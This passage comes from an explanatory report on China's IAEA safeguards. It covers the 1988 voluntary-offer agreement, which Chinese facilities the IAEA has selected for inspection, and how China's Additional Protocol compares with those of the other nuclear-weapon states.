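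The rules are stricter for some harmless uses than for weapons. If China wants to use safeguarded uranium in an alloy or a ceramic, for a purpose unrelated to nuclear energy, Article 13 requires it to agree with the IAEA beforehand on how safeguards will end. It needs no such agreement to withdraw the same uranium for a weapon. The drafters probably kept the alloy rule from the model text, which was written for states that may not make weapons, and added the right of withdrawal because China may make them.

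China can also end the agreement. Article 26 lets either side do so on six months' notice if, after consulting the other, it considers that the agreement can no longer serve its purpose. In practice this adds little to China's freedom, since China could remove every facility from its list much faster. An IAEA list of legal agreements updated in March 2026 still includes the 1988 agreement, so neither side had ended it by then.

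### What a clean finding proves

Under Article 28, inspections aim to detect, in good time, any withdrawal of significant quantities of nuclear material from selected facilities, unless the agreement allows it. The corresponding article in the model agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states refers to detecting diversion to weapons and deterring it through the risk of early detection. Article 28 mentions neither diversion to weapons nor deterrence, and the IAEA's glossary likewise lists unpermitted withdrawal as the only thing inspectors try to detect under a voluntary-offer agreement.

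Three versions of the same year at the enrichment plant illustrate this. In the first, all the uranium is either still there or has gone where the records show, and the IAEA has nothing to report. In the second, China gives notice and sends 20 tonnes of the 4% product to a military plant for further enrichment. The accounts still balance once the IAEA subtracts the 20 tonnes, so it again has nothing to report. In the third, two tonnes of the 4% product disappear without notice. They contain 80 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the 75 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity for uranium of this type. Inspectors are there to detect this third case, even if the missing uranium went to a power station.

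A clean finding is therefore good evidence that China's notices and records for its selected plants were complete, and that nobody removed a significant quantity of material without telling the IAEA. This has some value for China too, because it covers theft and removals by managers acting without the government's knowledge. But the finding is weak evidence that China has kept the material out of its weapons programme. China can lawfully withdraw uranium by sending a notice, so it has little reason to take it secretly and would probably get a clean finding whatever its intentions.

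The IAEA knows from China's notices how much material has been withdrawn, its composition and the date it left. But readers of the IAEA's annual conclusion cannot tell whether China withdrew any material that year. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows that the conclusion covers all five nuclear-weapon states in a single sentence, without indicating which of them, if any, withdrew material. The confidentiality rules make it hard for the IAEA to be more specific about China unless China consents.

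### What happens if the IAEA cannot verify

Although China entered the agreement voluntarily, it has binding duties while a plant is under safeguards. Article 17 lets the Board call on China to take any step the Board decides is essential and urgent for verification, without delay, even while the two sides dispute what the agreement means.

Under Article 18, if the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no unpermitted removal has taken place, the Board can call on China to remedy the situation immediately. If China does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can use its powers under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute. These include reporting the matter to all member states and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly, cutting off IAEA assistance, and suspending a member's rights. The Board must first give China every opportunity to provide further reassurance.

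China cannot use arbitration to challenge a finding the Board makes under Article 18, but it can ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement and can take part in the discussion. Other disputes about the agreement can go to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides.

The Board's powers are more useful against careless accounting or a local cover-up than against a decision by the Chinese government to stop cooperating. China has a veto in the Security Council, so a report there would be embarrassing but unlikely to lead to sanctions. China could also respond to a dispute about future access by removing the plant from its list. This would end the IAEA's right to keep inspecting the plant, but it would not settle a question about material that had already gone missing.

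### Safeguards that a foreign supplier requires

China is less free to withdraw when a foreign supplier has made inspection a condition of sale. Article 22 lets China use the 1988 agreement to meet such a condition for nuclear material. China notifies the IAEA of its agreement with the supplier and can ask the IAEA to apply the safeguards.

The IAEA may safeguard material equivalent in quantity and composition to what China bought, instead of the purchased material itself. Suppose a supplier sells China 30 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% on condition of inspection. China could use the imported uranium in a reactor that the IAEA has not selected, as long as 30 tonnes of equivalent Chinese uranium were under safeguards elsewhere. The supplier would know that its sale had not reduced the amount of such uranium under inspection, but it would not know from the IAEA what had happened to the uranium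 it sold.

China and the IAEA must ensure that the safeguarded amount never falls below what the supplier agreements require. If China had 35 tonnes of 4% uranium under safeguards and a supplier agreement required 30, it could withdraw five tonnes freely but would have to replace anything beyond that. The requirement can also outlast the 1988 agreement. If either side ended the 1988 agreement, China could ask the IAEA to arrange for inspection of this material to continue, and the supplier agreement would give it a reason to ask.

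Article 22 covers nuclear material, so it does not let China substitute one reactor or machine for another. A supplier that wants inspectors at a particular plant has to persuade China to list that plant or accept a separate agreement for it, and the IAEA must be willing to inspect it.

Not every supplier insists on IAEA inspection. According to a US government statement published on GovInfo, the federal publications service, the American nuclear agreement with China does not require IAEA safeguards on US exports. The statement relies on the prediction that misuse would end American nuclear cooperation and badly damage relations between the two countries.

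## Which facilities has China offered, and which has the IAEA inspected?

China had offered 30 facilities for safeguards by April 2026. The IAEA chooses from that list, and in 2024 it applied safeguards at two Chinese facilities. The Chinese government's statement that it "has submitted 30 nuclear facilities for IAEA safeguards" could be misread to mean that inspectors visit all 30.

The figure of 30 comes from China's report to the 2026 NPT review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Most of the facility types it lists are reactors: pressurized water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), research reactors, one heavy water reactor and one high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. It also lists a uranium enrichment plant and a reactor fuel production line. The ministry does not name the individual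 facilities.

An annex to the IAEA's annual report lists the facilities where the agency applies safeguards. *The Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists three in China: a power reactor at Rongcheng in Shandong province, a research reactor at Nankou near Beijing, and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. By 2022 the research reactor was no longer on the list, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). The IAEA's list for 2023 again has the Rongcheng reactor and the Shaanxi plant. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of nuclear policy, also counts two facilities for 2024.

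| Year | Selected facilities in China | Total in China | Total in the other four nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Power reactor, research reactor, enrichment plant | 3 | 8 |
| 2022 | Power reactor, enrichment plant | 2 | 8 |
| 2023 | Power reactor, enrichment plant | 2 | 8 |
| 2024 | Power reactor, enrichment plant | 2 | 8 |

The IAEA's published conclusion for 2025 covers all five states together and gives no separate figure for China.

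China's own list must have grown a good deal since the safeguards agreement took effect in 1989, when China had no working nuclear power station and had not yet built the enrichment plant or the high-temperature reactor that it now offers. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025) reported that China had 59 operating power reactors, up from 32 in 2016, and another 32 under construction. Comparing the 30 facilities on the list with those 59 reactors does not show what share of its industry China has offered, because some of the 30 are not power reactors and the IAEA often counts two reactors at one site as a single facility.

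The same article describes a 12-day IAEA mission in 2025 that reviewed "all of China's nuclear facilities", but this was a safety mission, not a safeguards inspection. Its 24 members, most of them senior regulators from other countries, assessed how China licenses and supervises its nuclear industry. Nuclear Engineering International's list of the areas they reviewed includes emergency planning, radioactive waste and the exposure of workers and the public to radiation, but not checking nuclear material against the accounts. The list also includes the links between safety and nuclear security, but security means protecting plants against theft and sabotage, which is separate from safeguards.

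### Qinshan and the research reactor at Nankou

The first reactor at Qinshan, on the coast of Zhejiang province, was China's first nuclear power station. It was a Chinese design and began supplying electricity in December 1991. It came under safeguards in the early years of the agreement. It was a sensible choice for the IAEA because China went on to sell Pakistan reactors based on it, so inspectors who knew Qinshan would already have understood much of what they found at Chashma, the Pakistani site.

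Qinshan is missing from the lists for 2019 and 2023, so the IAEA had stopped applying safeguards there by 2019. The IAEA can stop inspecting a plant whenever it likes, and the plant stays on China's list of offered facilities, so Qinshan may well be one of the 30.

The HTR-10 at Nankou is a small reactor that Tsinghua University built to test the high-temperature technology later used at Rongcheng. It left safeguards between 2019 and 2022. The IAEA may have dropped it because it could learn more from the larger reactor at Rongcheng, or China may have removed it from its list. These explanations would be quite different evidence about China, but the annual lists do not show which is correct. China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states whose number of facilities under safeguards changed between 2019 and 2024.

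### The Russian centrifuge plant in Shaanxi

The Shaanxi plant is at Hanzhong, in the south-west of the province. It separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium using centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin very fast. Russia supplied the centrifuges in the 1990s on the condition that China put the plant under IAEA safeguards.

This was an unusual demand to make of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Wang and Xu explain in *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* that supplier countries typically ask China for safeguards commitments only on more sensitive items and technology. Centrifuges clearly belong in that category, because an operator can use them to make weapons material by connecting them differently or passing the uranium through several times.

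A plausible aim of Russia's condition was to show other governments that Russian centrifuges in China were making civilian fuel. Russia can hardly have expected inspections to keep China from making weapons, since China had been making them for three decades with its own plants. The condition probably also makes the plant harder to withdraw from inspection. The 1988 agreement would let China take it off the list by giving notice, but China would then have to explain itself to Russia.

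Russia, China and the IAEA worked out the inspection method together in the Tripartite Enrichment Project. Normally the IAEA has to agree only with the host country on what inspectors may see, but the most sensitive secret at Shaanxi was how the centrifuges were built, and that secret belonged to Russia. Russia had an interest in protecting it, while the IAEA needed to know what the centrifuges produced.

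These aims can be reconciled. Inspectors can check the accounts by weighing and sampling cylinders outside the centrifuge halls. To find out whether the plant is enriching uranium beyond the declared level, they can wipe surfaces near the machines with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium. Neither check requires anyone to open a centrifuge or measure its parts.

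The Shaanxi plant is also attractive to the IAEA because it is probably the only place where inspectors regularly work around Russian centrifuges. The IAEA's list for 2023 includes enrichment plants in nine countries, but none in Russia, whose only selected facility is a uranium store at Angarsk. What inspectors learn at Shaanxi would be valuable if Russia sold such machines to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

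### The high-temperature reactor at Rongcheng

The IAEA had selected the HTR-PM reactor at Rongcheng by 2019, while it was still under construction. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2021. Early selection helps inspectors because cameras and measuring instruments are much easier to install before a reactor becomes radioactive.

HTR-PM needed a new inspection method because of its fuel. A pressurized water reactor uses large fuel assemblies, each with its own serial number. They stay in the closed reactor for a year or more, so inspectors can count them and then rely on seals and cameras. HTR-PM uses hundreds of thousands of graphite pebbles, each about the size of a billiard ball and containing tiny grains of uranium. Inspectors cannot tell individual pebbles apart, and because the pebbles move through the reactor while it is running, there is no convenient moment to count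 them.

A rough calculation shows how this changes the task. Suppose that an ordinary fuel assembly contains 450 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, and that a pebble contains 7 g of uranium enriched to 8.5%:

*one assembly: 450 kg × 0.04 = 18 kg of uranium-235*

*one pebble: 7 g × 0.085 = about 0.6 g of uranium-235*

A thief would need either five assemblies or about 126,000 pebbles to get 75 kg, which counts as a significant quantity. Stealing the pebbles would take much more work, but a missing assembly is obvious, while a small error in counting pebbles, repeated over several years, could hide a large loss. Inspectors therefore have to treat the fuel partly as a flow, as they would at a plant that handles powder or gas, and keep reliable counts of the pebbles that enter and leave the reactor.

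China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China and the IAEA jointly developed the safeguards method for this reactor after the IAEA selected it, and that the work contributed significantly to the IAEA's capabilities. That assessment is reasonable, since no other pebble-bed power reactor is running. The access is modest, at no more than 50 inspector-days a year.

China also stood to gain, because a non-nuclear-weapon state that bought a reactor of this type would have to put it under safeguards, and the sale would be easier if the IAEA already knew how to inspect it.

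China has also given the IAEA technical help largely unrelated to inspections on Chinese territory. In 2007 it joined the programme through which member states support safeguards research, and it has since worked on verification tools and the uncertainties in measuring nuclear material. A Chinese laboratory belongs to the network that analyses samples for the IAEA. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which represents the country in dealings with the IAEA, has set up a joint centre with the IAEA to train people in safeguards and nuclear security.

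This help is useful, but it is a poor measure of how much inspection China will accept, because a Chinese laboratory can analyse samples from other countries for years without inspectors entering another Chinese plant. It probably matters more for its effect on what Chinese officials know. China had almost no safeguards expertise in the early 1980s, but it now has specialists who have designed an inspection method with the IAEA and could advise their government on which kinds of access would expose secrets.

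### How a plant gets onto China's list

Chinese companies usually need to offer a facility when they are importing nuclear equipment or technology, as Wang and Xu, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, describe. The procedure starts abroad:

1. The foreign supplier asks for safeguards. Whether it does so depends largely on the nuclear cooperation agreement between its government and China's.
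2. The Chinese importer obtains the consent of the organisation that will use the equipment and of the authority above it.
3. The importer then needs approval from the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, the agency that oversees China's defence industries.
4. The China Atomic Energy Authority gives a written undertaking to put the facility on the list that China offers to the IAEA.

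Officials responsible for military industry can therefore stop an offer before the IAEA hears about it. This strongly protects any site with both civilian and military work, in addition to the limits that the 1988 agreement places on inspectors.

The import contract includes the same promise. According to Wang and Xu, it normally cites the agreements between the two governments, limits the equipment to facilities that China has offered and that are subject to IAEA safeguards, and confirms that the equipment is for peaceful purposes only. The lawyers treat the offer as a commercial term to be kept to a minimum, and advise Chinese companies to check whether a supplier is asking for more than is usual in nuclear trade between the two countries.

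China's promise to list a facility gives a supplier little assurance on its own, because the IAEA chooses which listed facilities to inspect. If the IAEA never selects a plant, China has kept its promise even though no inspector has visited. This has been the usual outcome, since the IAEA was applying safeguards at only two Chinese facilities in 2024.

The procedure supports the view that China offered plants mainly to gain access to foreign technology. The enrichment plant came from Russia, and the heavy water reactor on the list is probably at Qinshan, where Canada supplied two such reactors. But Wang and Xu write for companies arranging imports, so their account naturally concentrates on offers tied to imports. The reactors at Nankou and Rongcheng fit this view less well. China developed both itself, so a foreign supplier's demand is not an obvious reason for offering them. They are the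 best evidence that China sometimes lists a plant without being asked, although the prospect of exports gave it a commercial reason to list the one at Rongcheng.

### Why the IAEA selects so few

The IAEA decides how many of China's offered facilities to inspect, so the low number inspected is not evidence that China has refused inspectors. China's offer of 30 facilities also does not show that it has let inspectors into them. The annual lists do not explain the IAEA's choices, but the likely reasons are cost, the limited value of the findings, and a preference for plants where inspectors can learn something new.

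The IAEA spends most of its safeguards budget where it has a duty to inspect. In 2019 it had 125 facilities under safeguards in Japan, 67 in Germany and three in China, according to its annual report. Armenia, which has a single nuclear power station, also had three. When the IAEA is short of money, it can leave a Chinese reactor uninspected, but not a Japanese or German one.

French figures give a rough idea of how much inspector time more inspection in China would take. The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states, but France does. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that in 2024 the IAEA made ten visits to its three selected facilities in France, totalling 61 person-days, or about 20 per facility, even though two of the three handle plutonium. The formulas in China's agreement would allow at least 450 person-days at a single plutonium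 plant. If the IAEA inspected China's other 28 offered facilities at the French rate, it would need about 570 more person-days a year.

That is a substantial amount, but the IAEA could surely afford to inspect a few more Chinese plants if it thought they mattered. The stronger objection is that it would learn little from doing so. China has the right to withdraw material from safeguards, so even perfect accounts for all 30 facilities would not rule out military use.

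In 2023 the IAEA had six Chinese-built power reactors under safeguards in Pakistan, four at Chashma and two at Karachi, compared with one power reactor in China itself. The two at Karachi are of a recent Chinese design, the Hualong One. China also runs Hualong One reactors at home, but the IAEA does not inspect any of them. The IAEA also inspects the Chinese-built reactor in Algeria that caused the dispute of 1991. Using these reactors for weapons would break a safeguards agreement in Pakistan or Algeria, whereas the Chinese government could avoid a breach at home by first withdrawing the fuel from safeguards.

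The two remaining Chinese selections are consistent with the IAEA choosing facilities its inspectors can learn from. Shaanxi uses Russian centrifuges and the other is a pebble-bed reactor, and inspectors have few or no other places to study either technology. They would learn almost nothing from a standard pressurized water reactor in China, because they already inspect dozens elsewhere. HTR-10 also fits this pattern if the IAEA dropped it once the larger pebble-bed reactor was available. Shaanxi may also have stayed on the list because Russia, as the supplier, wanted safeguards applied there.

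There is still a case for selecting more plants. The voluntary offers were originally meant to share the burden of inspection fairly, and inspecting two facilities is a small burden for an industry with 59 operating power reactors. Many governments still complain that the burden is unequal. In 2025 the non-aligned countries asked all the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, and a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Japan has called for wider use of the existing offers. More inspections in China would make the system somewhat fairer even if they did little to detect weapons work, but the IAEA has evidently not thought this worth the cost.

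### Has China withdrawn material from safeguards?

The IAEA's statement for 2022 suggests that China may have withdrawn nuclear material that year. The statement, which Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes, gives the usual joint conclusion about the five states and then adds that there were "no such withdrawals" in France, Russia and the United Kingdom. It does not mention China or the United States there, so at least one of them probably withdrew material, but the IAEA does not say whether it was China, the United States or both.

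If China did, the material probably came from the Shaanxi plant. HTR-10 had left the list before 2022, so its removal cannot be the explanation. The simplest possibility is a routine civilian delivery of enriched uranium to a fuel factory that the IAEA had not selected.

The IAEA recorded no withdrawals in France or the United Kingdom in 2022, which is a difficulty for this explanation because both had selected enrichment plants that presumably also shipped uranium to customers. But Britain's agreement covers nuclear material in all its facilities, apart from exclusions for national security, so uranium can move between civilian plants without leaving the agreement. A routine delivery might therefore count as a withdrawal in China but not in Britain. It is also possible that only the United States withdrew material in 2022, from its one selected facility, a store at the Savannah River Site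 in South Carolina.

Later statements are even less informative. The conclusion for 2024, as quoted by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, does not identify which states had no withdrawals, so China could have withdrawn a large amount that year, or nothing. China could publish the quantities itself, but its April 2026 report on the treaty does not mention any withdrawals.

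## What did China accept in its Additional Protocol, and did the other nuclear-weapon states accept more?

China's Additional Protocol requires it to inform the IAEA about its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, but it does not give inspectors access to any more places in China. China signed it on 31 December 1998, and it entered into force on 28 March 2002, according to the IAEA's list of legal agreements. No other nuclear-weapon state had a protocol in force by then. The United States, the United Kingdom and France accepted more than China did, while Russia accepted about as little.

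### What China agreed to report

The IAEA published China's protocol in April 2002 as INFCIRC/369/Add.1, an addendum to the *Agreement of 20 September 1988 Between the People's Republic of China*. It follows the model text but leaves out or narrows many of the articles. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), a study from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares all five protocols article by article.

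The table shows the findings for China. The middle column lists the duties that non-nuclear-weapon states accept, as in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), which 13 European Union countries signed three months before China signed its own protocol.

| Article | What non-nuclear-weapon states accept | What China accepted |
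|---|---|---|
| 2.a(i) | Describe state-backed fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Nothing |
| 2.a(ii) | Supply operating information that makes inspections more effective or efficient | Nothing |
| 2.a(iii) | Describe and map every building on a nuclear site | Nothing |
| 2.a(iv)–(viii) | Report on the manufacture of sensitive equipment, uranium mines, ores, exempted material and certain wastes | Only activities for or with non-nuclear-weapon states |
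| 2.a(ix) | Report exports of listed equipment and materials, and confirm imports if asked | Exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, but no confirmation of imports |
| 2.a(x) | Describe plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Only plans that involve non-nuclear-weapon states |
| 2.b | Try to report sensitive research that the state does not fund or control | Only work with non-nuclear-weapon states, on request |
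| 3 | Meet deadlines for reports | The same |
| 4–9 | Allow complementary access and environmental sampling | Nothing |
| 10 | Receive the IAEA's statements about its activities and conclusions | Nothing |
| 11–15 | Follow rules on inspectors, visas, communications and confidentiality | The same |

China's protocol covers only its dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, so it leaves out most of China's nuclear industry. Germany, a non-nuclear-weapon state, has to describe every building on its nuclear sites, but the protocol would not require China to tell the IAEA if it built an enrichment plant for its own reactors with its own technology.

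China has to give more detail about exports. For each item it exports from the protocol's list, such as heavy water or major reactor parts, it reports what the item is, how much it sent, where the buyer intends to use it and when the item left China. These reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

Accounts of the protocol differ on imports. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), China reports imports from non-nuclear-weapon states as well as exports to them, but Uribe and colleagues found that China had dropped the clause on confirming imports of equipment. Both may be right, because China kept another part of the model protocol for its dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, and that part covers imports of uranium and thorium ore products for non-nuclear uses.

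China already did much of this reporting before the protocol. The IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991) records that China promised, in a letter of 15 November 1991, to provide information on its trade in nuclear material. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the promise covered trade with non-nuclear-weapon states in amounts above one effective kilogram. In 1993 China extended it to all imports and exports of nuclear material, and to exports of nuclear equipment. This reporting was voluntary, and China could have stopped it without breaking an agreement. The protocol made reporting on equipment a legal duty and added reporting on other kinds of nuclear cooperation.

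None of the articles China accepted gives inspectors access to any location. Under the model text, inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. They can look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. China left out all of these provisions. Without visits, there was also no need for the article on managed access, under which a state and the IAEA agree limits on a visit to protect secrets, so China left that out too.

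The protocol therefore does not provide for complementary access, as Hiroshima for Global Peace and the James Martin Center both say. Inspectors' access to Chinese plants still depends entirely on the 1988 agreement.

The protocol does make those ordinary inspections somewhat easier. The model protocol requires a state to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, and Uribe and colleagues list no Chinese change to this article. An inspector with such a visa can return to the Shaanxi enrichment plant without a new application that would reveal when the visit is planned.

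### How Chinese reports can expose programmes elsewhere

The case for asking nuclear-weapon states to report at all is that other countries buy from them, and a supplier can report a sale even if the buyer wants to hide it. According to *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history of the talks in 1996 and 1997, Spain argued that the IAEA could look for clandestine nuclear work only in countries with comprehensive agreements, but needed active help from other states to find it there.

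Suppose a Chinese company ships 20 tonnes of heavy water in May to a country that says it will use the water in a research reactor. China must report the export to the IAEA by 29 August. If the buyer has an Additional Protocol based on the model, the IAEA can ask it to confirm the delivery, and the buyer has 60 days to answer. Suppose the buyer confirms only 12 tonnes. The other eight might still be in transit, or one side might have made a clerical error. But they might also be at an undeclared reactor, where they could help to produce plutonium.

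The IAEA would then ask the buyer's country for an explanation. If the answer did not resolve the discrepancy, inspectors could visit the place where China said the heavy water was going, and take environmental samples at other specific locations. All of this access would be in the buyer's country. China would have to do nothing more after its report unless the IAEA asked it to clarify something.

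Such comparisons are normally confidential, but one undeclared purchase from China became public. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China without telling the IAEA. In June 2003 the IAEA reported this as a failure to meet Iran's safeguards obligations. Iran had also used some of the material in undeclared experiments. If China had reported the sale at the time, inspectors would have had a reason to ask about the uranium twelve years earlier.

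China's promise of November 1991 would not have covered this sale, even if China had made it earlier. The compounds contained about 1,330 kg of natural uranium, and each kilogram of natural uranium counts as 0.0001 effective kilograms:

*1,330 × 0.0001 = about 0.13 effective kilograms*

That is well below the threshold of one effective kilogram. The wider promise of 1993 had no such threshold and would have covered it. Small sales can matter because learning to process uranium takes far less of it than making a bomb.

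Export reports also help the IAEA decide where to look. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how staff map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, and long term if five years or more. Shorter routes receive more inspection. If China reported that it was helping a country with enrichment research, the IAEA might shorten its estimate of how soon that country could build a secret plant.

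Uribe and colleagues doubt that the Chinese and Russian reports add much, noting that customers with their own Additional Protocols already declare many of the same transactions. They consider the two countries' statement of cooperation more useful than the information reported.

That point is reasonable for customers that report honestly, but a second report is most useful when the first is false or missing. Also, not every customer has a protocol in force. Algeria, which has a Chinese-built research reactor, signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by mid-2025. The IAEA therefore could not use a protocol to make Algeria confirm an import, so a report from China would be more useful.

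The arrangement relies on China to report its exports fully. The IAEA may discover an omission if the buyer declares the item or inspectors find it, but the agency cannot visit the Chinese factory to examine the shipping records.

### Why China moved first

In October 1996, China and the other four nuclear-weapon states joined India in arguing that the title of the model protocol should refer only to comprehensive agreements, which would have left them out. China also opposed Belgium's proposal that each nuclear-weapon state should identify the measures it could apply.

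Non-nuclear-weapon states with large industries, such as Germany and Japan, were reluctant to accept new burdens alone. In January 1997 the chairman of the talks said that the commitments of nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states should proceed with "a certain degree of parallelism". When the IAEA's Board met on 15 May to approve the Model Additional Protocol, each nuclear-weapon state announced what it would accept. China and Russia offered to report on activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states, but did not offer complementary access. *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol* concludes that the Board could not have reached consensus without the five announcements.

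China later said, in a report that the United Nations (2000) circulated to the treaty's members, that it had made "important contributions" to completing the model. It had taken part since 1993, but it had also tried to keep its own obligations small. A draft said that the nuclear-weapon states would choose their measures after consulting the IAEA. China twice asked for these words to be deleted, and the final text leaves them out. China also tried to remove a reference to making safeguards more efficient, but failed. Other states wanted the reference partly because it covered the rules on inspectors and visas that China eventually accepted.

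China was also trying to revive its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States during these years. Most of the Chinese dates below come from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fact Sheet* (2004):

- **May 1996:** China promises not to assist foreign nuclear facilities that are not under IAEA safeguards. The promise follows a dispute with Washington over a Chinese company's sale of centrifuge parts to Pakistan.
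- **May 1997:** The government orders its companies to apply this policy. It sends observers to the Zangger Committee, a group of supplier states that agrees which exports should require safeguards, and makes its offer to the IAEA's Board.
- **September 1997:** China issues regulations on nuclear exports, with a licensing system and penalties.
- **October 1997:** China joins the Zangger Committee. President Jiang Zemin meets President Bill Clinton in Washington, and Clinton announces that he will certify China's non-proliferation record to Congress. China has promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran.
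- **January to March 1998:** Clinton submits the certification, and the cooperation agreement of 1985 finally takes effect.
- **June 1998:** China issues rules on exports of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.
- **August to December 1998:** China and the IAEA agree the text of the protocol, and China signs it.
- **February to March 2002:** China issues rules on supervising nuclear trade and foreign cooperation. The protocol enters into force the following month.

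American pressure could explain the export regulations and Zangger membership. China took both steps in the weeks before the summit, when Clinton needed evidence of better export controls to persuade Congress. Pressure explains the protocol less well. China signed it nine months after the cooperation agreement took effect, then waited more than three years to bring it into force. If China had adopted the protocol mainly to obtain American reactors, the United States would have been wise to insist on it before the agreement took effect.

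American influence on the original offer is harder to rule out, though the agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states is enough to explain the offer. The other four made announcements at the same meeting in Vienna, and China's closely resembled Russia's. But Clinton and Jiang had agreed in November 1996 to exchange visits, so officials were already preparing for a summit by then, and China may have been glad to have something more to show Washington.

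A simpler explanation for China's early ratification is that its protocol required very little. China had no visits to prepare for, while the United States had to identify places where civilian and defence work overlapped and prepare them for possible visits. Uribe and colleagues suggest this work may explain why the US protocol took so long. Britain and France had a different problem as members of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. Their protocols entered into force on 30 April 2004, along with those of most other member states.

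Russia's case does not fit this explanation well. Its protocol has no access provisions either, and it includes an exemption for Russia's security and national interests. The IAEA's Board considered the text in early 2000, but the protocol entered into force only in October 2007. A short protocol evidently made early ratification possible but did not guarantee it.

China also had reasons to bring the protocol into force. It had told treaty members in 2000 that it had signed, and being the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to finish offered some prestige for little sacrifice. In 2002 it announced that its domestic procedures were complete, in a statement to treaty members reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The foreign ministry has repeated the claim to be first ever since. The rules of February 2002 may explain the delay, because the government needed a reliable way to get information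 from Chinese companies and institutes before it could report on cooperation with other countries.

China was ahead only of the other nuclear-weapon states. Japan had accepted the whole model text and brought it into force in December 1999. By the end of March 2002, 61 states had signed additional protocols, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis of the American protocol.

### What the other four states accepted

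The United States accepted the most on paper, and Russia and China accepted the least. The table combines comparisons by Uribe and colleagues, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Hiroshima for Global Peace. The last column is for 2022.

| State | Facilities eligible for safeguards | Protocol in force | Complementary access | Security exclusion in the protocol | Selected facilities |
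|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civilian facilities | January 2009 | Yes, as in the model | Yes | One store |
| United Kingdom | All facilities, with exclusions for national security | April 2004; new text December 2020 | Yes, for activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | No | Enrichment plant and two stores |
| France | Those France designates | April 2004 | Yes, for activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | No | Fuel, reprocessing and enrichment plants |
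| Russia | Those Russia lists | October 2007 | No | Yes | One store |
| China | Those China lists | March 2002 | No | No | Power reactor and enrichment plant |

China's protocol leaves out every provision on access and every duty to report on purely domestic work, so China had little need for a national-security exclusion. The lack of one does not make its protocol stronger than the American protocol, which has one.

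The American exclusion is very broad. The United States can refuse access to activities, places or information of "direct national security significance" without justifying the refusal to the IAEA. It can also allow a visit but use managed access to hide sensitive things. Uribe and colleagues point out that the United States could in theory use the exclusion to block complementary access entirely.

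The American protocol still gives the IAEA a right it doesn't have in China, which is to name a place and ask to see it. The United States must then allow the visit or decide to invoke the exclusion, while China never faces that choice. The United States must also declare research sites that are not on the short list of plants under regular inspection, including several national laboratories.

The United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host a complementary access visit. According to the James Martin Center, the American protocol is meant to help the IAEA develop tools and techniques for complementary access elsewhere. Inspectors can practise, for example, at a large laboratory that has secrets to protect.

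Britain and France took an intermediate position. They report activities and allow visits where there is a link to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Both omitted the duty to describe every building on a site. France also rejected wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors take samples across a region to look for signs of hidden work. Britain allows such sampling only if it would help the IAEA establish that a non-nuclear-weapon state has no undeclared activities.

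Britain accepted a new protocol when it left Euratom at the end of 2020. The James Martin Center says the new text gives inspectors more opportunities to use safeguards techniques, so a nuclear-weapon state can expand its commitments later. China has not expanded its protocol, but by its foreign ministry's count, the list of facilities it offers for safeguards grew from nine in 2004 to 30 in April 2026.

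Each government chose which protocol articles to adopt, but the IAEA selects which facilities to safeguard, so the protocols are better evidence of what each government was willing to accept. China had more selected facilities in 2022 than the United States or Russia, and Russia had none in 2009. But the United States has made far more plants available for selection than China has.

By that measure, China was less willing than the three Western states to admit inspectors beyond agreed plants. It may have had more to protect, because its arsenal was much smaller than the American or Russian one and secrecy about its nuclear sites helped to protect it from attack. Its civilian and military industries also came from the same ministry, which would have made short-notice visits riskier. The negotiating record does not show how far these concerns influenced China's decision. France told the other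 negotiators in 1997 that the five states' commitments would have to differ because some had separated their civilian and military programmes, while in others the two overlapped.

### The demand for full safeguards in all five states

Many non-nuclear-weapon states want the five to accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear activities. The non-aligned countries, a large group of mostly developing states, repeated this demand at a treaty meeting in 2023. Egypt made a related proposal during the talks on the model protocol, asking for safeguards to apply "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner".

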